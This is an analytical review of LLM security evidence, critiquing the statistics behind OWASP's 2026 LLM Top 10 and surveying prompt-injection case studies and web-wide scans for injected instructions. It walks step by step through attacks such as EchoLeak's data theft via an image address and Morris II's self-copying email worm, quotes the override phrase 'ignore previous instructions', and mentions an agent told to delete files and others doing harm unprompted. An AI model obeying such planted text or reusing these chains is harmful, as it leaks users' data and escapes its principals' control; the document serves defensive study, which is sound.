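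About 95 percent of the records describe vulnerabilities rather than attacks. In the data behind MITRE's 2025 Top 25, fewer than one vulnerability in 200 was known to have been exploited. OWASP (2026) describes the new list's research as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents", which overstates the evidence because the collection is mainly bug reports.

About 29 people scored 20 candidate risks for importance in the survey that carries three quarters of the weight in the ranking. The survey for the 2017 web list had 516 participants. Hundreds of people may well have contributed to the 2026 document, but Invicti's phrase "the judgment of hundreds of practitioners" does not describe the survey.

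Of the 20 candidates, ten were existing entries, four were narrower risks that the working group merged into those entries, and six were new risks that it kept off the published list. The calculation then reordered the ten existing entries. The records could therefore move prompt injection down the list, but could not remove it or add a new risk.

To combine the two sources, Lambros and Wilson put the vote and the record counts on a common scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

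**blended score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × record score**

The scores below are invented.

| Invented scores | Vote | Records | Blended | Place by vote | Place by blend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk A | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk C | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.40 | 3 | 4 |
| Risk D | −0.8 | 1.8 | −0.15 | 4 | 3 |

Risk D trails Risk C by 0.6 in the vote. Because the vote counts three times as much as the records, D must lead by more than 1.8 in the records to overtake C. It leads by 2.8, so it moves up.

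According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose these weights because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the practitioners' judgement. A low weight is sensible given the quality of the data, but Lambros and Wilson do not report how the order would change if the records counted for, say, 10 or 40 percent.

Data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption were ranked by vote alone. The incident records were given no weight for these three risks because the number of cases the classifier had missed could not be estimated.

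| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change | Placed by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | vote and records |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | vote and records |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 | vote and records |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 | vote and records |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 | vote alone |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 | vote alone |
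| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 | vote and records |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | down 1 | vote and records |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 | vote alone |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 | vote and records |

Invicti calls excessive agency's move the "biggest climb on the list", but its own figures show that unbounded consumption rose further. This mistake is common in coverage of the list, and it obscures the fact that unbounded consumption got its place from the vote, even though OWASP promoted this edition on its use of incident data.

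Excessive agency is still worth singling out because Lambros and Wilson call it the only risk that clearly moved. They repeated their calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values for the vote and the records, then sorted the ten risks into three groups by how far their positions overlapped. Excessive agency moved up into the middle group. Unbounded consumption leads the bottom group and reached the top five in about a third of the runs.

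The published order is more precise than these results support. Prompt injection reached the top three in 99 percent of runs and sensitive information disclosure in 95 percent, but which ranks first depends on the method. A simpler version of the blend, which uses the order of the risks but not the distances between them, puts sensitive information disclosure first. Lambros and Wilson therefore report a tie.

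The paper also does not rank the last four entries, because the runs show no clear order among them, but OWASP numbered them seventh to tenth. Improper output handling did fall out of the top half, but it could as easily have dropped two or three places as five.

### Correcting the record counts

Language models, rather than people, labelled the records, and they made mistakes. Two figures describe these. Precision is the share of the records filed under a risk that belong there. Recall is the share of the records that belong under a risk that the classifier filed there. If both are known, the basic correction is:

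**estimated true cases = labelled cases × precision ÷ recall**

| Invented figures | Labelled cases | Precision | Recall | Estimated true cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk E | 200 | 90% | 60% | 300 |
| Risk F | 400 | 30% | 80% | 150 |
| Risk G | 20 | 50% | 1% | 1,000 |

Risk F has twice as many labels as Risk E but half as many true cases, because most of its labels are wrong. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model that corrects for the same two errors and also carries the uncertainty in precision and recall through to the final ranks.

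Precision was 93 percent for prompt injection and for supply chain, but 31 percent for hidden context exposure and 13 percent for vector and embedding weaknesses. Hidden context exposure is hard to separate from prompt injection because an attacker may extract an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection.

Risk G shows the effect of assuming error rates instead of measuring them. All 323 separate hand checks of precision used vulnerability records. For the AI-harm records, Lambros and Wilson assumed a precision averaging 50 percent and, for 16 of the 20 risks, a recall of about 1 percent. An assumption like that can turn 20 labelled cases into an estimated 1,000. They describe it as conservative, and it does widen the uncertainty, but it also lets a few news stories heavily influence the estimate.

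The paper is unclear about whether the correction raises or lowers a count when precision is low. Lambros and Wilson write that risks with low precision get "large upward corrections", but low precision should lower a count, as it does for Risk F. They also compare the correction to correcting a bathroom scale that reads two pounds heavy by subtracting two pounds. A count should rise only if the classifier missed so many real cases that low recall outweighed low precision. "Upward" is probably a wording mistake. If the code did raise these counts because of low precision, hidden context exposure would look more common than it is, while prompt injection would change little.

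A second, more important inconsistency concerns records that fit none of the 20 risks. Lambros and Wilson first describe a vote among three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) that could mark such records as out of scope, and report that 2,394 were. They later write that the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never used that option and assigned a risk to every record, including the roughly 38 percent of the human-checked sample that fitted none.

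There were most likely two sets of labels. Lambros and Wilson list the base labels and the three models' votes as separate files in their public repository. They also tested Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek against the base classifier, which would be odd if those models were the base classifier. Counting the out-of-scope labels in the base file would show whether this is correct.

If this reading is right, more than a third of the records behind the ranking probably fit none of the 20 risks. Lambros and Wilson report that the base classifier put too many records under sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and cross-modal safety bypass (getting round a model's safety rules with images, video or audio). They argue that the corrections deal with most of the excess and that the order of the risks still holds.

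Lambros and Wilson's description of the out-of-scope records is also hard to reconcile with their totals. They call the 2,394 records real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. But only 342 records came from the AI-harm database, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 must have come from the vulnerability databases. Many of those are probably ordinary software bugs, because they were found by a keyword search that Lambros and Wilson acknowledge pulled in anything that mentioned "AI" or "machine learning".

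### How closely the vote and the records agree

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two analysts each mark ten of 20 risks as urgent and agree on 14 of the 20, or 70 percent. If they had marked ten each at random, they would have agreed on about half, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

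Comparing rankings requires weighted kappa, which counts a ten-place difference in a risk's position as a larger disagreement than a one-place difference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Lambros and Wilson found a weighted kappa of 0.20, so the rankings from the vote and the incident records differed about 80 percent as much as two unrelated rankings would.

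The 90 percent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the relationship between the two rankings could be anything from slight disagreement to moderate agreement. The interval is wide partly because only 17 of the 20 risks could be compared and partly because most of the record-based ranks are very uncertain.

Lambros argues in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) that the low score reflects the project's categories rather than its experts. The databases count product flaws, whereas the voters were judging danger. This is a good reason not to blame the voters, but it also means the comparison cannot show that they were right.

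Five risks had the largest disagreements. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

| Risk | Rank in the vote | Rank in the records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

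Prompt injection's range of ranks in the incident records does not overlap with its range in the vote, so the gap is probably real. But the records are compatible with both fourth place and eighteenth, so OWASP's remark that prompt injection would miss the top ten on raw incidents alone is less certain than it sounds.

Its score in the final blend was probably also higher than twelfth place suggests. The working group merged cross-modal safety bypass into an existing entry and added its records to that entry's total. That entry was apparently prompt injection, since Invicti reports that the 2026 version of prompt injection covers cross-modal attacks. If so, some of the records that supported prompt injection's first place were deepfakes and other cases that the classifier misfiled.

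Lambros and Wilson suggest that memory poisoning and attacks through MCP tools are too new to have left many public records. This is more plausible for the MCP attacks, which researchers first described in 2025, than for memory poisoning, which is older. Either way, the records are only weak evidence against the vote here, because a range from sixth to twentieth covers most of the possible positions.

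Misinformation has the widest gap between the vote and the incident records, and OWASP treats the records as a warning. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP writes that wrong answers turn into wrong actions, and "that failure lands more often than the vote assumes". Lambros and Wilson are more cautious, putting the probability that the two rankings disagree at 99 percent but adding that this does not measure how much the vote underrates the risk.

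Their caution is justified because misinformation's high rank depends on the AI-harm records, for which nobody measured precision. If misinformation is also one of the 16 risks with an assumed recall of 1 percent, that assumption could account for much of its rank. The classes also overlap. For example, a fake video of a politician could count as misinformation, weaponised abuse or cross-modal bypass.

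Lambros and Wilson similarly attribute the 863 records under weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. That can explain only some of them. Even if every AI-harm record were in this class, at least 521 of the 863 would still have come from vulnerability databases. Most of these seem more likely to be misclassified software flaws.

Published accounts differ about which risk the vote and the incident records agree on most closely. Infosecurity Magazine names sensitive information disclosure, while Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity names excessive agency in OWASP's announcement. Lambros and Wilson's findings support the magazine's account. They found sensitive information disclosure near the top of both rankings, with a range of roughly first to sixth in the records. Even this match is somewhat suspect, because the base classifier put too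 many records into some classes, including this one.

### What "robust" means in this study

Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" despite the weak agreement. They based this on a test of whether better labelling would change the ranking. Four challengers, the three models named earlier and Mistral Large, relabelled a set of records. Lambros and Wilson decided before the test that a challenger had to beat the base classifier's balanced accuracy to win. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across classes, so common classes do not dominate the score.

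The base classifier scored 0.863, and the challengers scored between 0.691 and 0.744. Lambros and Wilson also compared the base classifier's order of risks with the order in 1,200 human-checked records and found a rank correlation of 0.918. None of the challengers produced a clearly better order.

The test suggests that the order of the risks in the records depends little on which of these models labels them. It cannot show that the vote is robust, because the vote does not depend on the labels. The published list was also bound to be fairly stable, because the vote supplied three quarters of the score for seven entries and the whole score for the other three.

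The test also does not confirm the ranking against incidents. Every classifier used records from the same databases, so attacks absent from those databases were missing from every version. The four challengers were not an especially hard test either, since they all came out in 2024 or 2025.

Lambros and Wilson write that a quarter-weight signal that agrees weakly with the vote "is doing exactly what it was designed to do". But strong agreement would presumably have counted in the vote's favour too, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the vote.

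A more basic problem is that one person decided the correct label for all 1,200 human-checked records. The reviewer labelled each record from its text, then looked at the three models' votes and made a final decision. The first label differed from the models' consensus in about 900 records (75 percent), but the final label differed in only 553. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases after seeing it.

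Some of those changes were surely improvements, because a reviewer can easily overlook the best match among 20 overlapping classes. But the final answers are not independent of the models, and three of those models were then tested as challengers. A second reviewer working independently would show how much the answer key depends on one person's reading of the definitions. Lambros and Wilson call the use of a single reviewer their central limitation. They also disclose that the ranking's author served as its statistical reviewer.

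The study's only outside check found poor agreement. OWASP's agentic security group had separately curated 46 incidents involving agents. When Lambros and Wilson classified these against their 20 risks, they reproduced only 26 percent of the labels. They present this as modest corroboration. The result is better than random guessing among 20 classes, but even allowing for the imprecision of such a small sample, agreement would have to be much higher before the labels could be called reliable.

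Both authors lead the project whose list they were testing. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, adds that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind. The authors disclose the weak kappa in their abstract, call the work exploratory, and have published the whole answer key, including the reviewer's first labels.

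Lambros and Wilson removed the original database identifiers from the records, which makes duplicates harder to find. The same flaw often appears in CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV, and they do not mention removing duplicates. If duplicates remain, a flaw in an open-source library could be counted two or three times, while a flaw in a commercial assistant might be counted once. A reader could still look for duplicates by comparing the text available for 6,142 of the records.

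### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP's explanation, the defence effect, is that few successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. But Lambros and Wilson did not measure how often attackers try, how often they succeed or how much companies spend on defence. They explained this disagreement, like the other four, after seeing the result.

The defence effect also applies less to vulnerability records than to attacks. Blocking a thousand hostile emails does not change the number of CVE records. Makers of AI products cannot remove the underlying flaw, so they can lower that number only by limiting what an injected instruction achieves, enough that nobody reports it as a vulnerability. This may have kept some cases out of the databases.

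People at OWASP are less positive about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now considered as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". These views are compatible with the defence effect if the defences that work are the ones around the model, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are stopping the injections themselves.

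Companies were spending heavily to prevent data leaks long before language models, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks near the top of the incident records. Heavy spending on defence therefore does not always produce a low count. OWASP would need to explain why it does for prompt injection but not for data leaks. Perhaps data can leak in many more ways.

Low incident counts alone cannot establish that defenses work, but Invicti goes further than OWASP and says they "mean the defenses are working". By that reasoning, advocates of any risk on the list could cite a lack of incidents as proof that the risk is important.

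In the RockCyber post, Lambros prefers a different explanation. A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular version of a product, but in a prompt injection the model is following text, as it was built to do, so there may be no faulty version, no patch and no vendor who agrees that anything is wrong. If this explanation is right, the databases would undercount prompt injection even if nobody defended against it.

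He also points out that victims may not notice, because monitoring software usually checks for errors, retries and malformed output, while a model that follows a planted instruction gives a fluent and confident answer.

Some cases may be in the records under another label, because each record got only one even when it fitted several classes. The 93 percent precision for prompt injection means that records with that label usually belong there, but the paper gives no recall figure to show how many others the classifier missed.

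The simplest possibility is that attackers seldom use prompt injection because other methods work better. The records would then be roughly right, and the voters would be overrating at least its present harm.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Operators' logs show many attempts and few successes, and the success rate rises sharply when testers switch the defences off |
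| Attackers seldom try | Logs show few attempts, even against poorly defended applications |
| Victims do not notice or report attacks | Operators who start logging tool use find successful injections they had missed |
| The databases suit other kinds of flaw | Prompt injection makes up a much larger share of bug bounty reports (flaws that companies pay outsiders to find) or of incident responders' private files |
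| The cases are under another label | The count rises substantially when reviewers may give one record several labels |

Which explanation is right matters less to a developer than to OWASP. Lambros recommends limiting what a model can reach and requiring authorisation for an agent's actions, which is worthwhile whether prompt injection ranks first or twelfth. He would spend first on the risks that rank highly in both the vote and the records, then adjust for the company's own exposure.

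Only the last explanation in the table can be tested without new data. Two reviewers could independently relabel the 1,200 published records, giving each record as many labels as it needs. If prompt injection rose close to the top of the ranking, the one-label rule would explain much of the gap. If it barely moved, the gap would have to be explained by attacks and attempts that never reached these databases, and operators' logs would be the best place to look for them.

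## How published attacks on language model applications have changed

Case studies can show whether attacks have become more elaborate, because they follow an attack from the first planted text to the damage. The records behind OWASP's 2026 ranking can't show this because each got a single label. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues compared 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) and found that recent attacks go through more stages than early ones. They argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides this change.

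Their count rises, but the rise depends heavily on three early cases and one coding decision, and nearly all the attacks are researchers' demonstrations. Their complaint about the name is stronger, as the EchoLeak flaw illustrates.

### Seven stages

A kill chain lists the steps an intruder takes to reach a goal. Security teams have used one for network intrusions since 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to "promptware", their word for text, images or audio that make a language model application behave like malware.

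| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text gets into the model's input | Bing Chat reads a poisoned web page |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions should prevent | Role-play talks the model out of its rules |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model work out which files and tools it can reach | An attack probes an unfamiliar application before choosing its next step |
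| Persistence | The instructions outlast a single response | ChatGPT saves them in its memory |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders | ChatGPT reads fresh instructions from GitHub pages |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications, users or devices | An email assistant copies the attack into outgoing mail |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The application leaks data or runs the attacker's code |

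Brodt and colleagues separate the first two stages because getting text into the input does not guarantee that the model will follow it. They present the chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict taxonomy, and attackers can skip or merge stages.

In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm that went through five stages. They emailed hidden instructions to an address served by an AI email assistant, which stored the message in its searchable database. When the assistant later retrieved the message to draft a reply, the instructions made it leak personal data and copy the instructions into the reply, which could then infect the recipient's assistant.

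### The counts by period

The counts below come from the paper's case-by-case table. The averages are calculated from the same table.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Four or more stages | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Five stages | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| With persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| With lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Average number of stages | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

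The paper gives three different counts for its main result, the number of attacks with four or more stages. The abstract of the version that Brodt and colleagues posted on 10 February 2026 gives at least 21. The introduction gives at least 15, which is the figure for the last period alone, and the table adds up to 22. The text also gives both five and six as the number of persistent attacks in 2024, and the individual cases support five. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the trend.

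Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, but only three cases date from 2023. After that, the share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58 percent of 12 cases to 71 percent of 21. Randomly assigning the cases to these two groups would produce a difference at least this unlikely almost half the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.47). The longest attacks did not get longer either. Morris II had five stages in March 2024, and no case through January 2026 had more.

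Command and control also remained rare. Only two attacks controlled the application through prompts alone, one on ChatGPT in October 2024 and one on Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. In other cases the attacker used a prompt to install ordinary malware, which then took over.

### How far to trust the trend

The trend depends most on how persistence is coded. Brodt and colleagues count planted text as persistent if it stays in a long-lived store that the application searches, such as an email in a mailbox. They did not count attacks that used only a poisoned web page as persistent, although the text on a page can also remain there for the next visitor. Both of the three-stage attacks from 2023 used web pages. If web pages counted, the share of attacks with four or more stages would be 2 of 3 in 2023, 8 of 12 in 2024 and 16 of 21 afterwards, and the trend would almost disappear.

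A trend that depends so much on treating emails and web pages differently is weak evidence that attackers have changed their methods. There is some reason to make the distinction, because the assistant may retrieve an email from the victim's mailbox in answer to many later questions, while an attack on a web page works only when the assistant visits that page.

The "lateral movement" category is also broader than its name suggests. In four of its 11 cases, the attack abused permissions the application already had. In one, a calendar invitation made Google Assistant open Zoom on the victim's device and stream video. This seriously invaded the victim's privacy, but the attack did not spread to another person.

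Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases rather than a random sample. According to the paper's references, 12 of the 36 cases come from Johann Rehberger, who tests AI products and publishes the flaws he finds. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, co-wrote the studies behind three more cases, each with five stages. Eight of the 21 cases in the last period date from August 2025, the month of the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. The counts therefore partly reflect what a small group chose to study and when it published.

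New products also made new attacks possible. For example, attackers could plant instructions in an assistant's memory only once assistants had memory. None of the cases before 2025 targeted an AI coding assistant, but seven of the 21 later ones did. These assistants can often run commands and access passwords, so an attack on one can do more damage than an attack on a chatbot that only answers questions.

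Very few of the cases involved theft. Brodt and colleagues describe the Freysa case of November 2024 as the first with real financial impact, but Freysa was a public game in which people competed to persuade an AI agent to release cryptocurrency. The 482nd attempt succeeded, and the agent released about $47,000.

The collection is much better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how often criminals use them. Researchers made production systems store hostile instructions, pass them on and act on them, so developers should plan for all three.

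### Is "prompt injection" a catch-all?

Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" now covers attacks with very different properties. An early injection changed a single chatbot answer, while later ones could survive into new sessions, move between applications or operate devices in someone's home. They think the shared name encourages developers to look for a single fix, usually a better input filter. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an article for a general audience, calls the discussion of these attacks "dangerously myopic" for the same reason.

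One recommendation is for developers to assume that some hostile text will get in and to limit what it can do next. An application with no memory and no powerful tools is at less risk than one with both, even if the same injection works on each. A developer who tests only whether injections succeed would rate the two equally.

They also say that researchers have neglected defences for the later stages, but their review only partly supports this. They found no defences against reconnaissance. However, they describe three classes of defence against lateral movement, as many as under initial access, and seven against actions on objective, the last stage, compared with five against jailbreaking.

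OWASP could reply that its ranking is meant to name the ten problems developers should consider first, not to describe the sequence of an attack. It could also say that prompt injection belongs in the ranking as the entry point, since the later stages depend on it, and that developers who want the steps can look in a catalogue of techniques such as ATLAS.

MITRE breaks each ATLAS case study into steps, gives the attacker's purpose for each step and links it to the next. The entry for an email worm like Morris II has seven steps, from testing prompts on a public model to leaking personal data. ATLAS also has headings for persistence, command and control, and lateral movement, but MITRE didn't add lateral movement until October 2025, 19 months after Morris II.

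OWASP's agentic list also fills part of the gap. It has entries for memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, according to *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained*, a guide by the vendor Speakeasy. Persistence and spread therefore already had names when Brodt and colleagues published their paper, which cites neither OWASP's lists nor ATLAS.

The objection is fair when applied to the LLM list alone, but much less fair when applied to all the lists together. How strong it is depends on how many developers read past the first heading.

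### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal information from it by sending an employee an email. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual and did not need to open the email or click on anything.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later analysed the public information about it. The attack worked as follows:

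1. The email passed Microsoft's filter for injected instructions because its wording seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
2. Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked a question. The researchers had filled it with sections on common office topics, so it matched many different questions.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. It selected the most sensitive information in its input and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
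4. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed this one because the link used a less common format.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. A security rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request. It contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen information in the address.

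The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have seen little more than a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the details in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration of data theft from Bing Chat in June 2023, and others from Slack's assistant and from Copilot itself in August 2024. In a blog post about Ravia's article, Willison called EchoLeak "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile source or could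 steal only limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

### The same attack in four lists

| List | Entry for EchoLeak | What a defender learns | What a defender could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | Prompt injection | Text in an incoming email can control the assistant | The data left through an image address and an approved Microsoft service |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent goal hijack | An outsider can redirect the assistant's work, so it should have limited access | The attack did not need a tool for sending messages |
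| ATLAS | A case study, marked as an exercise | The email, the search for data and the theft formed one chain, which got past several protections | How important the attack is compared with others |
| CWE | CWE-74, the general class of injection flaws | Untrusted input reached a component that acted on it | The component was a language model, so cleaning the input is not a reliable fix |

Ravia considers prompt injection the best match for EchoLeak in the OWASP LLM list, but also files it under LLM02 and LLM04 without naming the edition. The codes have changed meaning between editions, with LLM04 covering denial of service in 2023 and data and model poisoning in 2025. Ravia probably meant the 2025 edition, since EchoLeak was not a denial-of-service attack, but a reader who consulted the 2023 edition would prepare for a different attack.

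Reddy and Gujral instead classified each step separately and needed five of the ten entries in the 2023 list. They put the hostile email under prompt injection, its retrieval under excessive agency, the outgoing link under insecure output handling, the leak under sensitive information disclosure, and the hidden source under overreliance. Classifying each step is much more useful to a defender than the single label, because each entry suggests a different place to stop the attack. It is also a lot of work, and few organisations will do it for every incident.

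The agentic list's label, goal hijack, fits EchoLeak well, and Fidelis Security, a vendor, calls the attack the clearest example of it. But a developer could not have stopped EchoLeak by removing the assistant's email-sending tool. Copilot could not send the data by email, so the attacker used the browser instead.

MITRE added EchoLeak to ATLAS on 30 June 2026, more than a year after its public disclosure. Another ATLAS case, the 2023 attack on ChatGPT through a plugin, could have shown defenders earlier how EchoLeak got data out. The two attacks targeted different products, but in both, the model put stolen text into an image address and the user's software loaded the image. This is a good reason to read case studies as well as headings.

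The CWE label is the least informative. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which tracks changes to the record, EchoLeak was first labelled CWE-77, command injection, then changed to CWE-74, the broader injection class, on 20 February 2026. GCVE's version of the record (2025) still had only CWE-74 in November 2026, while *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, continued to show CWE-77.

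MITRE published a specific CWE entry for prompt injection seven months before EchoLeak was disclosed, but EchoLeak's record never used it. Anyone who counts prompt injection flaws by that label will therefore miss one of the best-known examples. This is only one record, but it supports the suspicion that the databases list some prompt injection flaws under other labels.

The severity scores for EchoLeak also differ, with Microsoft giving it 9.3 out of 10 and NVD giving it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, while NVD assumed neither. A ranking that uses severity, as MITRE's Top 25 does, would weight the flaw differently depending on which score it used.

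### Does a finer label lead to a better defence?

Ravia wants narrower classes and proposes one called "LLM scope violation". It covers attacks in which text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to the stack overflow, a specific kind of buffer overflow. Once programmers had a name for stack overflows, they could design a defence called the stack canary, which is a value in memory that reveals an overflow when it changes.

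The comparison explains why a narrower name can help. But a stack canary checks whether a known value has changed, and there is no equally clear sign that a model has used data improperly. For example, an employee may well want Copilot to compare a supplier's email with an internal contract, so using both together isn't necessarily improper. Aim Security also has a commercial interest in the term because it sells protection against scope violations.

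Reddy and Gujral's assessment of defences supports the more general point that the best place to stop an attack is not always where it enters the system. They expected strict limits on which sites the browser may contact to prevent the automatic leak, but did not expect marking outside text as untrusted to do so. They ran no experiments, so these are judgements. They also contradict themselves, writing elsewhere that a hard separation between outside email and internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak.

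A similar attack, ShadowLeak, shows why the ways data can leave an application need as much attention as the ways malicious instructions can enter it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from August 2026, describes how researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent searched the inbox and visited a web address containing the stolen data. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

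EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both use indirect prompt injection by email, but in ShadowLeak the request that sent out the data came from the AI service's own servers. Browser rules like those that nearly stopped EchoLeak would not apply, and the victim's employer might see nothing in its network logs, so the AI provider would have to restrict or monitor the agent's web requests. A defender who knows only that both attacks are prompt injection cannot tell who needs to act.

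### Cases that MITRE added in 2026

MITRE's newer case studies extend the collection past January 2026, but they do not use the same seven stages. MITRE added 13 case studies to ATLAS between 30 January and 30 June 2026, of which nine were exercises and four were incidents. Many describe attacks from 2024 or 2025, so they cannot be used to extend the year-by-year trend.

Some of the exercises were longer attacks, such as HiddenLayer's web page attack on OpenClaw, which combined entry, persistence, and command and control. Others were short. Invariant Labs showed that instructions hidden in a tool's description could do serious damage without using memory or spreading. An agent that read the description copied passwords and other credentials from the user's computer into the tool's input, which sent them to the attacker.

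The four incidents look less like the chains that Brodt and colleagues describe. In July 2025 someone planted a prompt in Amazon's Q coding extension that told its agent to delete files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The other three did not depend on hidden instructions to a model. In one, code in the altered Postmark tool copied users' emails. In another, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities. In the last, a group used stolen credentials to get around the safety rules on Microsoft's AI service.

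Four incidents are too few to show what attackers prefer. Researchers publish their most elaborate attacks, but thieves have good reason to hide theirs, and MITRE might never have learned of a theft as hard to notice as EchoLeak.

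## What attackers have been observed doing to deployed systems

Field measurements cover attacks that people have planted on live systems, rather than researchers' demonstrations. Scans of public web pages have found thousands of injected instructions. Most were pranks or attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away, and very few were attempts to steal data. Some of the most serious events of 2026 involved attackers using a model as a tool, or agents doing harm with no attacker directing them. Lists of application flaws handle both kinds of event badly.

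### Injections on public web pages

The most detailed scan is by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and then checked the 27,860 matches, since many pages quote these phrases only to explain them. Of those matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

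At that rate, an assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years. Real assistants don't browse at random, and the search missed anything worded unusually or written in another language, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount.

To learn more about the injections' purposes, the researchers added others from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The combined set has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. One injection can have several purposes, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

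| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the totals imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had both. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 81 percent of the injections themselves. Only 1.8 percent were in visitors' comments and posts, where a stranger could most easily plant one. Much of the "offensive" activity is therefore probably site owners trying to spoil the output of programs that copy their pages, which is a nuisance for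 whoever runs those programs but much less serious than a stranger reading someone's mail.

Search manipulation is more common than theft but comes from few sites. For example, 541 of the promotional injections were on a single host, with identical wording that told the model to treat a page as the authoritative source on its subject. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were aimed at the system prompt and four at other secrets. They were on ten pages. Even if all ten came from Common Crawl, they would make up one in 120 million of its pages.

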